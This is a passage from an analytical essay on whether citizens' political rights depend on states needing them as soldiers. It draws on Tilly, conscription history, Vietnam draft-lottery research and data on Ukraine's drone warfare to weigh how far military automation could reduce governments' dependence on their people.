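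A patron can also give a state less reason to build lasting institutions. The 2016 conference paper *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* finds that autocracies with strong allies responded to military pressure by taking as much wealth as they could in the short term rather than building durable tax systems. This supports Tilly's view that war does less to build a state when someone else provides much of its security.

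Latin America is harder for Tilly to explain. In 1954 soldiers governed thirteen of its twenty states, but they had been intervening in politics long before the Cold War. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Angel Centeno argues that the region's wars were too few and too limited to build strong states. Governments paid for them with foreign loans, customs duties and printed money, and divided elites did not want to arm the poor. Chile won a war with Peru and Bolivia in 1883, gained their nitrate fields, and could then rely on export taxes. Centeno's account fits Tilly's point about easy revenue, but it suggests that a state needs some administrative capacity and a fairly united elite before war can strengthen it.

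In other states, the army was too weak. GSDRC, a governance research service, summarizes work on Africa showing that some states lost their monopoly of force to rivals within their borders. Armies there did not always overshadow everything else, although Tilly had said that armies in client states did.

South Korea and Taiwan both depended on American arms and spent decades under authoritarian rule, including two military takeovers in South Korea, yet both moved to democracy from the late 1980s. A foreign-armed military evidently doesn't rule out democracy for good. But both governments had reasons to listen to their citizens that an oil state might lack, because they conscripted most young men, taxed their people and developed industry quickly.

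### How machines would differ

A ruler can never be completely sure of the men who use force on his behalf. The hired, enslaved and foreign-armed soldiers in these cases all had their own interests. They wanted pay, and they could desert, mutiny or seize power. *Armies, elite bargaining and statebuilding* criticizes Tilly for including armies in his account without looking closely at how they work or how they relate to political power.

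In 1979, the shah of Iran had one of the best-equipped armies in the region, with much of its weaponry bought from the United States. After months of mass protest and desertions, its commanders declared neutrality on 11 February, and the monarchy fell the same day. Machines that followed orders would not have deserted or declared neutrality. A ruler also would not need to pay them well to prevent a coup, and would have less reason to split them into rival forces, as Saudi Arabia did with its army and National Guard.

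Machines would therefore remove the main danger that Tilly saw in client armies. A ruler with obedient machines might be safer from his generals than any sultan was. That would be worse for his subjects, because quarrels between rulers and soldiers sometimes gave them an opening. The danger to the ruler would instead come from whoever could issue commands, change the software or stop repairs. A few insiders might be able to carry out a coup that once required whole regiments. A foreign supplier could have similar power over the ruler. Afghanistan's army, which the United States had funded for almost two decades, collapsed in the summer of 2021 as American troops and the contractors who maintained its aircraft left.

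These cases are less useful for predicting what would happen to an existing democracy. Mamluk sultans and most client dictators had never made a broad bargain with their subjects that they could take back. The Italian cities are a closer comparison, since many had citizen armies and elected councils before they hired foreigners. In many of them a single lord took over during the same period, but he may have hired mercenaries because he was afraid to arm the citizens he had removed from power. Venice hired soldiers for centuries and remained a republic, though one governed by its nobles, until Napoleon abolished it in 1797.

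## Did citizens lose influence when democracies ended conscription?

Several rich democracies have given up mass armies. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, France sent its last conscripts home in 2001, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. If rulers concede rights only because they need people to fight, these governments should since have taken back some rights, or at least paid less attention to voters. These cases test the idea only partly, because all three countries still needed soldiers, though far fewer.

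### Why armies grew and shrank

Before railways, an army had to carry its supplies or take food from the land it crossed. A large army soon ate everything within reach, which is one reason Napoleon's armies moved so quickly. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that the difficulty of supply kept armies small however willing people were to fight. Trains made it possible to supply millions of men, and the telegraph to command them.

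Onorato and his co-authors collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years in which those powers were at war:

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The change came after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, in a campaign in Italy. From then on, wartime forces were on average about 2 million men larger and included another 2 percent of the population. The researchers found no similar increase after 1789. The French revolutionary army of 1794 had about 732,000 men, twice as many as France's largest army earlier in the century. But the French army of 1918 was more than six times the size of Napoleon's in 1812.

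States that wanted big armies might also have built more railways, which would make railways seem to matter more to army size than they did. But Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war tended to take over existing lines and seldom laid more track.

Railways also seem to have changed who served. Many states had conscripted men long before railways, but had usually let those with money buy their way out. Longer railway networks were correlated with universal conscription but not with conscription in general. The middle classes therefore began to serve in large numbers only in the late nineteenth century, a few decades before the world wars and the suffrage reforms that came with them. A government can probably ignore conscripts' families more easily if it drafts only men too poor to hire a substitute than if it also drafts middle-class men.

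In the late twentieth century, lasers, radar, computers and satellites let armies hit targets precisely from far away, so they had less reason to mass troops near the enemy. After 1970, roughly when modern cruise missiles became practical, the share of the population that great powers mobilized for war fell by about 2 percentage points, which cancelled out the rise after 1859. This half of the argument is weaker because great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller forces disappears without the two world wars in the data. Countries that acquired cruise missiles also did not become significantly more likely to end conscription.

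### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons started to replace manpower before cruise missiles did. According to The Baffler's *Our New War Machines*, an essay by a former American soldier, the United States used its nuclear arsenal in the 1950s to make up for the Warsaw Pact's advantage in troops. Britain made the exchange more openly in 1957, when its government announced that it would rely more heavily on nuclear deterrence and end national service. It called up its last conscripts in 1960.

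When Onorato and colleagues replaced cruise missiles with nuclear weapons in their analysis, they got similar results, so one can't tell from their data which mattered more. They also found sudden changes in the size of Britain's forces in 1914 and 1954. The 1954 change came too early for cruise missiles, but two years after Britain's first nuclear test.

Still, some countries with nuclear weapons continued to need conscripts. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and kept drafting men for almost four decades. The United States sent conscripts to Korea and Vietnam because its nuclear arsenal could deter an attack on the country but was of little use in a limited war.

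Politics also helped to decide when each country stopped conscripting. Richard Nixon promised in his 1968 campaign to end the draft, which the Vietnam War had made widely hated, and the president's authority to induct men expired on 30 June 1973. France passed its law suspending conscription in 1997, after the Cold War, when it wanted professional soldiers it could send abroad. Germany had cut service to six months before it stopped drafting men. In the United States, at least, people used their political influence to get out of military service, so the end of the draft was partly a sign of that influence.

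### What happened to rights

None of the three countries narrowed the general right to vote when it stopped drafting men. In the United States, the right to vote at 18 outlasted the argument for it. Campaigners for a lower voting age had said that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 the Twenty-sixth Amendment gave the vote to 18-year-olds. The government stopped drafting them two years later, but the voting age stayed at 18.

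Civil liberties show no single trend. Congress put new limits on domestic surveillance in 1978 and loosened many of the rules after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. France was under a state of emergency for almost two years after the Paris attacks of 2015. The end of the draft seems unlikely to have caused the loosening in 2001 or the French emergency, since both governments were reacting to terrorism, and countries with conscription have adopted emergency powers too.

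Public social spending is a larger share of national income in all three countries than it was when they stopped drafting men. Much of the increase comes from ageing populations and expensive health care, so it doesn't prove that governments became more generous, but they didn't dismantle the welfare state once they needed fewer soldiers.

Taxes on the rich fit the argument better. The top American income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1973 to 28 percent in 1988. But Germany cut its top rate from 53 to 42 percent between 1999 and 2005, while it was still drafting young men. Britain still had a top rate of 83 percent on earned income in 1978, long after its last conscripts were discharged. Scheve and Stasavage link high taxes on the rich to mass war, which had ended decades earlier in all three countries, so the draft may be the wrong thing to look at.

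Legislatures gained some formal power over the use of force. In November 1973, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. It requires the president to end American involvement in hostilities after about 60 days unless Congress approves. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, and the rule remained in force after Germany suspended conscription in 2011. In 2008, France amended its constitution to require parliamentary approval for operations abroad that last more than four months.

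This record fits poorly with the expectation that rights would decay quickly, but comparing the years before and after the draft ended can't isolate the effect of ending it. American politics changed in 1973 for many reasons, including Watergate and defeat in Vietnam. Researchers have had more success isolating the draft's effects on opinion.

### Does a draft turn people against war?

On 1 December 1969, American officials drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which they would call up young men. Only men born on the first 195 dates drawn were liable to be drafted. Because the draw was random, any later political difference between men with low and high draft numbers probably came from the threat of being drafted.

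In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker used a survey of members of the high school class of 1965, who were interviewed before and after this lottery. Men with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic. Green and Hyman-Metzger, summarizing lottery research in *Supplementary Material For “The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites’ Racial Attitudes”* (2024), note that these effects appeared only among men bound for college. Perhaps most of the others had already served or settled their draft status by 1969. The difference in views on Vietnam was still visible in 1997, but the difference in general ideology had faded.

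Other studies of the draft lottery found weaker or different effects. In one from 1971, men at risk of being drafted were no more likely than other students to sign an anti-war petition. Another suggested that facing the draft may have made men less politically active and more conservative. A 2019 study found no lasting effect on party loyalty or turnout.

The draft therefore made at least some of the men it threatened oppose a particular war, but there is little sign that it made them more active citizens. Even though the numbers were assigned at random, comparing men with high and low numbers can't show how a whole country changes when the draft ends, because men with high numbers still lived in a country with a draft, and many had brothers or friends with low numbers.

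Survey experiments come closer to that comparison by asking people to imagine a war with or without a draft. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that conscription reduced public support for war, according to The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011). In *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found that the effect depended on party. In their first experiment, in February 2011, they asked about sending American troops to defend South Korea, according to Peace Science Digest. A draft significantly reduced support among Democrats, though by less if they heard that it would spread the sacrifice more equally. Republicans didn't respond to the draft or to the information about equal sacrifice.

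People may dislike a draft partly because it is unfair, so a fairer draft could make it easier for a government to win support for a war. This is nearly the opposite of the usual hope that governments would fight less if everyone's children had to serve.

Members of Congress also respond when their own children might have to serve. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) compared legislators who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age. Because a child's sex is largely a matter of chance, the two groups should otherwise be similar. An earlier version of the paper covered 9,210 children of 3,693 legislators who were in office during the world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Having a draft-age son made a legislator 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and support recovered once the son was too old to be drafted.

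However, these votes were about conscription, so they don't show that the same legislators would have voted against going to war. A legislator who opposes the draft to protect his son can still support a war that others will fight.

### From opinion to restraint

If conscription makes voters more cautious, countries that use it should start fewer conflicts. Margulies (2024) tested this in *Drafting restraint* with records of 177 states from 1816 to 2011 and found no evidence for it. If anything, both conscript and volunteer armies were associated with a higher likelihood of starting conflicts.

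Margulies thinks that conscription often reaches too few people to frighten a government. Denmark conscripts only about 6.5 percent of the men in each age group. More than 11 million draft-age people served in the American military between August 1964 and March 1973, but only about a fifth of them were draftees. More than 57 percent of eligible men avoided service legally, and influential families were often the best at using the exemptions. Margulies adds that if a large share of the population served, more families would fear a war, but the government would have a bigger army and might be more confident of winning.

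This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery. States in dangerous neighbourhoods are more likely both to conscript people and to fight, which could hide a restraining effect of conscription. Margulies acknowledges this and tries to allow for the level of threat, but threat is not randomly assigned. Still, his findings make it unlikely that conscription has a large restraining effect in most countries.

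Atkinson, Fahey and colleagues (2021), in *Conscription Systems, Political Survival, and Battlefield Deaths*, looked at how many soldiers governments were prepared to lose. They separated universal conscription, including random lotteries, from selective conscription, which lets a government spare the groups it depends on. Britain, for instance, exempted Ireland during the First World War to avoid angering nationalists there. They found that in conventional wars since 1800, countries with selective conscription suffered on average about 13,000 more battle deaths than countries with universal conscription or volunteers, nearly three times the usual number.

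They then matched American deaths in Vietnam to the soldiers' home counties. Before the lottery, when local draft boards had wide discretion, deaths were 32 percent higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in those with competitive ones. After the lottery, the gap closed. Total deaths fell too, but Nixon had begun withdrawing troops months before the first draw, so the lottery can't explain the whole decline. The change in the gap between counties is better evidence of the lottery's effect, though the gap might also have narrowed for other reasons as the ground war wound down.

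If Atkinson and colleagues are right, the end of the Vietnam-era draft may have made the American government more careful with soldiers' lives. Volunteers are expensive to recruit and replace, so casualties among them raise the government's costs, and they can also lose it votes. David Karol and Edward Miguel estimated that George W. Bush would have won nearly 2 percentage points more of the national vote in 2004 without the American dead and wounded in Iraq.

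Voters kept some influence over war without a draft, largely because casualties could turn them against it. Anger over Iraq helped Democrats win Congress in 2006, but Bush responded by sending more troops. The war in Afghanistan lasted almost twenty years and seldom dominated an election. It killed about 2,500 American soldiers, a small fraction of the number killed in Vietnam. When a volunteer army loses few people, most voters may have little reason to object to a war, even though they are free to do so.

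### Wars with fewer casualties

Machines could weaken this remaining restraint. Sauer and Schörnig (2012) note in *Killer drones* that democracies made up 24 of the 34 countries then listed as holding medium or heavy drones. Wealth explains part of this, but they think drones also appeal to democratic governments in particular. Drones seem cheaper than piloted aircraft and keep a country's own troops out of danger. They also seem to allow precise strikes, which suits governments that want to obey the laws of war and spare civilians.

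Philosophers since Immanuel Kant have expected much the same concerns to make democracies peaceful. Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who had to fight and pay for a war would be very cautious about starting one. Sauer and Schörnig reply that cautious citizens weigh the likely deaths and expense, so they might accept a war if both looked low enough. This applies mainly to wars of choice, such as humanitarian interventions, because the public tolerates heavy losses when it thinks the country's survival is at stake.

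Their main example is the bombing of Libya in 2011. When the campaign passed the time limit set by the War Powers Resolution, the Obama administration argued that it didn't need approval from Congress because the operation was limited and put no American ground troops at risk. The House of Representatives refused to authorize the campaign but also voted down a bill to restrict its funding, and the operation continued. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress had passed the year the draft ended, lost some of its force once a president could fight without losing soldiers.

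Libya supports only part of the case. NATO also used piloted aircraft there, so drones didn't make the war possible by themselves, and presidents had bypassed Congress before. Sauer and Schörnig make a theoretical argument and don't test whether countries with drones start more wars. They also think free debate could lead democracies to use these weapons more responsibly. But the legal reasoning used in 2011 would apply at least as well to a campaign by autonomous weapons.

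The Baffler's essay goes further, claiming that citizens can control their military only because they can choose whether to die in its service. The record since 1973 doesn't support that broad a claim, because American voters and courts kept other ways to constrain the government, including control of the military budget. The essay is more convincing on a narrower concern, also raised by Craycraft, about wars in which none of a country's own soldiers die.

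Nuclear weapons had already weakened citizens' control over one kind of war. An American president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, and a few thousand people could carry it out. Yet presidents with this power have lost elections, obeyed court rulings and, in Nixon's case, resigned. A government can therefore escape public control over a very destructive weapon while remaining subject to it in the rest of politics.

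### Two ways to read the record

The optimistic reading is that rights no longer depend on recruitment, whatever first produced them. People have built parties, courts and habits around the vote, and politicians who won office through elections have little reason to abolish them. Ingesson and colleagues' finding that conscription didn't protect democracies from collapse fits this view. So do the examples of Ireland, which has not conscripted anyone since independence, and Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy.

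On the pessimistic reading, rights can outlast their causes for a while, and these causes remain in part. The United States stopped drafting men but has required most young men to register since 1980. France and Germany only suspended conscription, and several European countries have recently brought it back. All these governments still needed volunteers, workers and taxpayers. Even Costa Rica needed workers and taxpayers. It also had no army to use against its own people, whereas a state with an automated military would have a strong one.

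Volunteers also have a different kind of leverage from conscripts. A government that is short of recruits can raise their pay or cover their university fees. These benefits go only to those who enlist, rather like the privileges that French kings sold to guilds. A volunteer force might protect soldiers' interests quite well without giving the government much reason to listen to anyone else.

Both readings fit what has happened since 1973, and waiting longer won't necessarily settle the matter, because the pessimistic reading doesn't specify when the decline should happen. It would be more useful to compare Finland, Austria and Switzerland, which kept conscription, with the many similar countries that ended it. If rights still depend on recruitment, countries that ended conscription should gradually do worse on elections and civil liberties, after allowing for income and outside threats. If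 they don't, recruitment probably wasn't what kept rights in place. A few examples won't be enough. Hungary ended peacetime conscription in 2004 and its democracy weakened after 2010, but democracy also weakened in Turkey, which kept conscription.

Even a clear result would not show whether rights depend on the government's other needs. Answering that would require looking at what stops a government that tries to take a right away. If it backs down only after strikes, tax resistance or a shortage of recruits, citizens' usefulness still protects them, and automation could remove that protection. The right does not depend on their usefulness if the government obeys a court or accepts an election defeat when nobody can withhold anything it needs, but no democracy has yet been tested in that position.

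## How many people does a highly automated military still need?

Even if cheap drones make the infantryman obsolete, as Smith predicted, governments could still depend on their citizens if it takes a great many people to fly, repair, supply and build the drones. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies have built their tactics around drones and both still recruit tens of thousands of people a month.

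### Degrees of autonomy

A person steers a *remotely controlled* weapon and decides when it strikes. Most small attack drones in Ukraine work this way. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its live video and flies it into the target. A *partly autonomous* weapon performs some tasks itself, such as following a planned route or homing in on a vehicle the pilot has picked. A *fully autonomous* weapon selects and attacks targets after someone activates it. The person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

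Armies already use all three, but full autonomy is rare. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes unpiloted flying bombs, some of which find their targets by detecting emissions. These arguably meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, cites the head of Ark Robotics, who estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. That is one executive's guess, and outsiders often can't tell how much a human did in a particular strike.

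Partial autonomy has had mixed results. "Pixel lock" software keeps a drone on its target during the last part of the flight. One drone commander told Watling in August 2025 that his pilots would never use it while they still had a video feed, because it made them much less effective against most targets. It worked better against air defence systems, antennas and other drones, which have regular outlines. The software may have improved since then.

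Autonomy in this sense is about whether a person or the weapon selects the target, so it is a poor guide to how much labour the weapon saves. A landmine selects its victim without an operator or any AI, but somebody has to lay it. Software that guides five bombers to their targets can reduce the number of pilots needed by four, even if a person still approves every strike. That approval affects people's power to refuse an order, but their leverage as recruits depends on how much work is left for humans.

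### What drones have replaced

Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre. LSE IDEAS (2026), a British think tank, expected production to reach 7 million in 2026, up from near zero in 2022.

Estimates of the damage these drones do depend on who is counting and what they count. Euromaidan Press (2026) cites an outside estimate by the French Institute of International Relations that drones' share of casualties rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to around 80 percent in 2025. Ukrainian officials have given both lower and higher figures. The commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put drones' share at about 60 percent in late 2025, but he was counting all targets hit, according to UNN's *Unmanned systems account for up to 60% of enemy casualties*. President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that drones caused about 96 percent of Russian casualties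 in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months*. All these figures are rough, because officials have an interest in making their drone programme look good and nobody outside can count the casualties behind Russian lines.

Even 96 percent would not mean that drones had replaced nearly all soldiers. Artillery caused most battlefield casualties in the First World War, and armies still needed millions of infantrymen. In Ukraine, drones have taken over much of the killing that artillery used to do, and rifles were already a minor cause of death. ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, an interview with the military analyst Rob Lee, attributes 2 percent of Ukrainian casualties to small arms. Infantry mainly occupy ground and keep the enemy out of it, and Watling concludes that they will remain the core of Ukraine's effective forces.

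### Holding a kilometre of front

Drones have nonetheless let Ukraine hold ground with very few infantry. Military Times' *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres. A commander in the Azov Brigade described areas with no Ukrainian infantry, where drones spot the enemy, artillery fires and mines block the way. East of Pokrovsk, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun held a position for weeks without a crew.

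A rough calculation shows how much labour automation could save. According to Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* (2025), Lee and Michael Kofman found as few as six Ukrainian infantry per kilometre in some sectors, where several hundred troops would normally stand. Drone crews add to that number. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes a Russian drone group that received 560 drones a day and had an authorized strength of 293 people. It covered eight sectors averaging 4 kilometres each, which works out to about nine people per kilometre. National Herald's *Ukraine grapples with troop shortage as war enters 5th year* puts Ukraine's whole force at about 1 million and the front at about 1,250 kilometres, or about 800 people per kilometre.

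| What is counted | People per kilometre |
|---|---|
| A conventional infantry battalion | Several hundred |
| Ukrainian infantry in the thinnest sectors | 6 |
| The Russian drone group | 9 |
| All of Ukraine's armed forces | 800 |

Six infantry and nine drone troops per kilometre would add up to fewer than 19,000 people along the whole front. But Ukraine has about a million people in uniform, and Military Times cites analysts who think it needs 300,000 more.

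The figure of 15 people per kilometre of front is too low because it combines crews from one army with infantry from the other, and leaves out artillery, air defence, supply, the teams that strike deeper targets, and anyone to relieve the people at the front. The figure of 800 is too high because it includes sailors, trainers, hospital staff and others far from the fighting. Ukraine's military did not shrink as drones spread. Zelensky gave its size as 880,000 in January 2025, and it has grown since, though without drones Ukraine might have needed an even larger force or lost more ground.

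Ukraine's frontline units are small partly because the army is short of soldiers, and not only because drones have reduced the need for them. Units often have only 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength, and some have as little as 30 percent. Watling found that this weakened Ukraine's defences and let Russian soldiers slip through in groups of two to five. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026), Ukraine doesn't have enough forces to fully exploit the advantages its drones create. Drones and infantry therefore still complement each other, because a commander gains more from extra infantry when drones have opened a gap in the enemy's line to send them through.

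### The people behind the machines

Drones are cheap, but each one takes a lot of labour. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia's Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* describes a battalion of Rubicon, a Russian drone organization, that has 54 strike teams, a medical section of 12, an ordnance platoon of 26, and a support platoon of 25 for transport and vehicle recovery. FPV teams also need reconnaissance crews to find their targets, and Watling reports that one such crew's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes. He estimates that a single attacking company is likely to need a battalion of supporting assets.

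Bigger drones don't necessarily reduce the number of people a military needs. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, the defence institute that published Watling's paper, older large drones can need 150 to 200 people each, including mechanics, pilots and targeting crews.

Official claims allow a rough estimate of people per flight. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch founded in 2024, reported more than 100,000 sorties in the first half of November 2026, according to UNN's *An impressive figure* (2026). That is about 6,700 a day. In June their commander, Robert Brovdi, said the branch made up about 2.5 percent of the armed forces, or some 25,000 people, which gives nearly four people per daily sortie. He wants it to reach 5 percent, and if it had done so by November, there would have been seven or eight people per daily sortie.

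Ground robots save labour more directly. Ukraine's robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, according to defence ministry data in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most of the robots carry supplies. Bidochko reports that only 2 percent of their tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade involve combat, and that they now do all the brigade's evacuations of the wounded and dead. Elsewhere on the front, Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch a trapped soldier before a seventh brought him out alive.

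Ground robots still have human drivers. The RAND commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that they don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but that an operator survives when his robot is destroyed. This affects recruitment because an army at war needs recruits mainly to replace losses. A Ukrainian General Staff model from 2024 estimated that ground robots could cut losses by up to 30 percent in the units they supported. Zelensky said in 2025 that Ukraine was recruiting 25,000 to 27,000 people a month. Even if every recruit replaced a casualty and every unit got the full benefit, Ukraine could recruit about 8,000 fewer people a month. The actual reduction would be smaller because many recruits replace deserters.

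The analysts, programmers and factory workers behind these systems are harder to count. OSW found that 183 new companies entered Ukraine's aerospace industry in 2024, up from 41 in 2022. Ukrainian officials have said that the whole arms industry employs roughly 300,000 people, though many of them make shells, vehicles and other weapons. A soldier who moves to a drone factory is safer and can quit more easily, but the government still depends on his work.

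### What governments offer recruits

Ukraine badly needs soldiers but struggles to make people serve. In March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said about 2 million men were evading service and around 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. Ukraine has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59, including many who are unfit to serve. The evaders would amount to almost 30 percent of that group, though some may be younger or older. That share is close to the share of conscripts missing in much of southern France around 1800.

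Drones have also made the infantryman's job worse. The Kyiv Independent's *Behind Ukraine’s manpower crisis lies a bleak new battlefield reality for infantry* (2025) describes a 54-year-old who spent 146 days in a dugout on his first mission because moving in or out was so dangerous.

The government has used both force and concessions. In 2024, it lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25, while parliament dropped a proposal to let soldiers go home after 36 months. The next year, the government offered men aged 18 to 24 about $24,000 and other benefits to fight for a year. In June 2026, Fedorov introduced higher pay for infantry and fixed terms of service, a version of what parliament had refused soldiers two years earlier. By then, many men had already hidden rather than serve without an end date.

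This looks like bargaining in Tilly's sense, but over the terms of service rather than control of the government. The public kept some influence even though martial law postponed the national elections due in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, parliament put two anti-corruption agencies under the prosecutor general's control, then restored their independence nine days later after large protests. Ukraine's need for its citizens may have contributed to that reversal, but the European Union was also threatening to withhold money.

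Governments at peace want more people too:

| Country | Change | What recruits get |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Men born from 2008 on must answer a questionnaire about service, under a law passed in December 2025 | About €2,600 a month for volunteers, and help with the cost of a driving licence |
| Denmark | Women turning 18 after 1 July 2025 enter the draft lottery; service rises from 4 months to 11 | Pay and military training |
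| France | A voluntary ten-month service from 2026 | At least €800 a month and a promise of service only on French territory |
| Croatia | Two months of compulsory training from 2026 | About €1,100 a month and an advantage in applying for public jobs |

Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2018 and Latvia in 2024, while Finland and Estonia never gave it up. Taiwan, which is preparing for a possible war with heavy drone use, lengthened its compulsory service from four months to a year in 2024 and roughly quadrupled conscripts' pay.

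Germany wants to grow its forces from about 184,000 soldiers to 260,000 by 2035. If too few people volunteer, the government needs another vote in parliament before it can call men up. The Social Democrats, part of the governing coalition, had resisted automatic conscription. Potential recruits and their families could therefore use their votes to influence the terms of conscription before anyone had to refuse an order.

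None of these governments offered new political rights, presumably because nearly all the recruits already had them. Danish women could vote in national elections from 1915, more than a century before they entered the draft lottery. Norway gave women the vote in 1913 and began conscripting them in 2015.

These reforms are weak evidence about the distant future, since generals can misjudge what the next war will require. But governments that have watched the war in Ukraine closely are planning for both more drones and more soldiers.

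### American and Chinese programmes

In August 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years, largely to deter China. Press reports said it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In 2025 the Pentagon began a larger programme, Drone Dominance, to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones. The defence secretary also told the army to equip every squad with them, so infantry will use the drones that might also replace them. The air force is developing uncrewed jets that fly with piloted fighters.

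The US Army has set up an organization called Mission Autonomy to combine existing robots and software for combat engineering, fires and logistics. Bidochko points out that two earlier army robot programmes stalled because they cost too much or their vehicles were too easy to destroy.

China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, ground robots and large undersea drones at a parade in September 2025. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier controlled more than 200 drones in a test. If that worked in battle, it would save far more labour than anything seen in Ukraine. But a test is much easier than a war in which the enemy jams radio links and hunts for the operator. China still has about 2 million people in its armed forces.

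### Talks on autonomous weapons

An international ban on lethal autonomous weapons could slow the replacement of soldiers. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a review conference in November 2026 gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument on these weapons but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity, and pointed to a UN committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

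In UN talks on killer robots, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks take place under a convention that works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

The main proposals also address only part of the problem. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. That would protect civilians better than the present rules, but a government could comply and still automate its supply trucks, repair shops and factories, and have one person approve the strikes of a hundred drones. To protect recruits' leverage, as the closing of the market in foreign soldiers may have done, a rule would have to limit how much of an army's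 work machines do. The talks are instead about human control over the use of force.

### If AI did the supporting work

Current systems reduce the need for pilots more easily than the need for mechanics. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, uses route-planning software to assign up to five heavy bombers to one pilot. Each drone may fly for more than 25 minutes to reach its target, but the pilot takes over for only a few minutes to line up the strike. According to the same report, an FPV that finds its own target would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for one with a pilot and automatic capture. Its maker claims that one automated drone could replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. At that rate it would cost less than the drones it replaced, but the maker has a financial interest in the claim.

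Letting each pilot run more drones shrinks a unit less than one might expect, because the unit still needs people for its other work. Suppose a hypothetical drone unit has 100 people, of whom 40 are pilots and 60 do everything else. If each pilot could run five drones instead of one, the unit could launch the same number with 8 pilots, but it would still need the other 60 people, for a total of 68. If machines also did three-quarters of the other work, the unit would need 8 pilots and 15 others, or 23 people.

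AI is much better suited to writing code and searching video for hidden vehicles than to digging a shelter under fire or fixing a damaged antenna in the mud. Human infantry can also still climb, jump and wade across obstacles that stop robots, according to RAND's commentary. A military could therefore automate most of its analysts' jobs long before those of its drivers and mechanics.

If automation cuts the number of people a unit needs from 100 to 23, its commander may keep the other 77. With enough drones, he could form four units from the original 100 people and have eight left over. States responded to railways similarly, by raising far bigger armies, and the pressure to match a rival's total force could again keep the demand for people high.

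Russia seems to be doing something like this. *A Return to Mass* (Whisler and Kofman, 2026) describes how Russia has expanded its forces during the war.

Russia's drone troops have grown especially fast. Brovdi, a Ukrainian commander, said they went from 86,000 at the turn of 2026 to 114,000 by early May, and that Russia planned to reach 168,000 by the end of the year (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*). He was describing his enemy, and he admitted that some of the figures might be wrong.

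Demand for people would fall decisively only if machines fought about as well without them as with them. A commander would then gain almost nothing from an extra thousand recruits and would spend the money on more machines. No army is near that point. Reaching it would require AI that could handle repair, transport and production in addition to choosing targets.

### Would a smaller force have more leverage?

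Armies might come to depend on a small, skilled minority long before they stop needing people. *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production*, the President of Ukraine's official account of a briefing, attributes 35 percent of the destruction and damage to enemy troops and other targets to the drone branch, which makes up 2 percent of Ukraine's armed forces. Each member of the branch therefore does, on average, more than 17 times as much damage as his share of the force would suggest. That ratio overstates what Ukraine would lose if he refused to fly, since he relies on infantry to protect him and other crews could take over some of his targets. Even so, a labor strike by a few thousand members of the branch would hurt Ukraine far more than one by the same number of clerks.

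Their leverage also depends on how quickly the army could replace them, and by that measure an ordinary drone pilot is much closer to a conscript with a rifle than to a knight. The knights Craycraft describes took about fourteen years to train. A Ukrainian army course for FPV pilots lasts close to two months, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, and an officer in one unit said the average pilot needed about three months of supervised flying before he could handle most missions alone.

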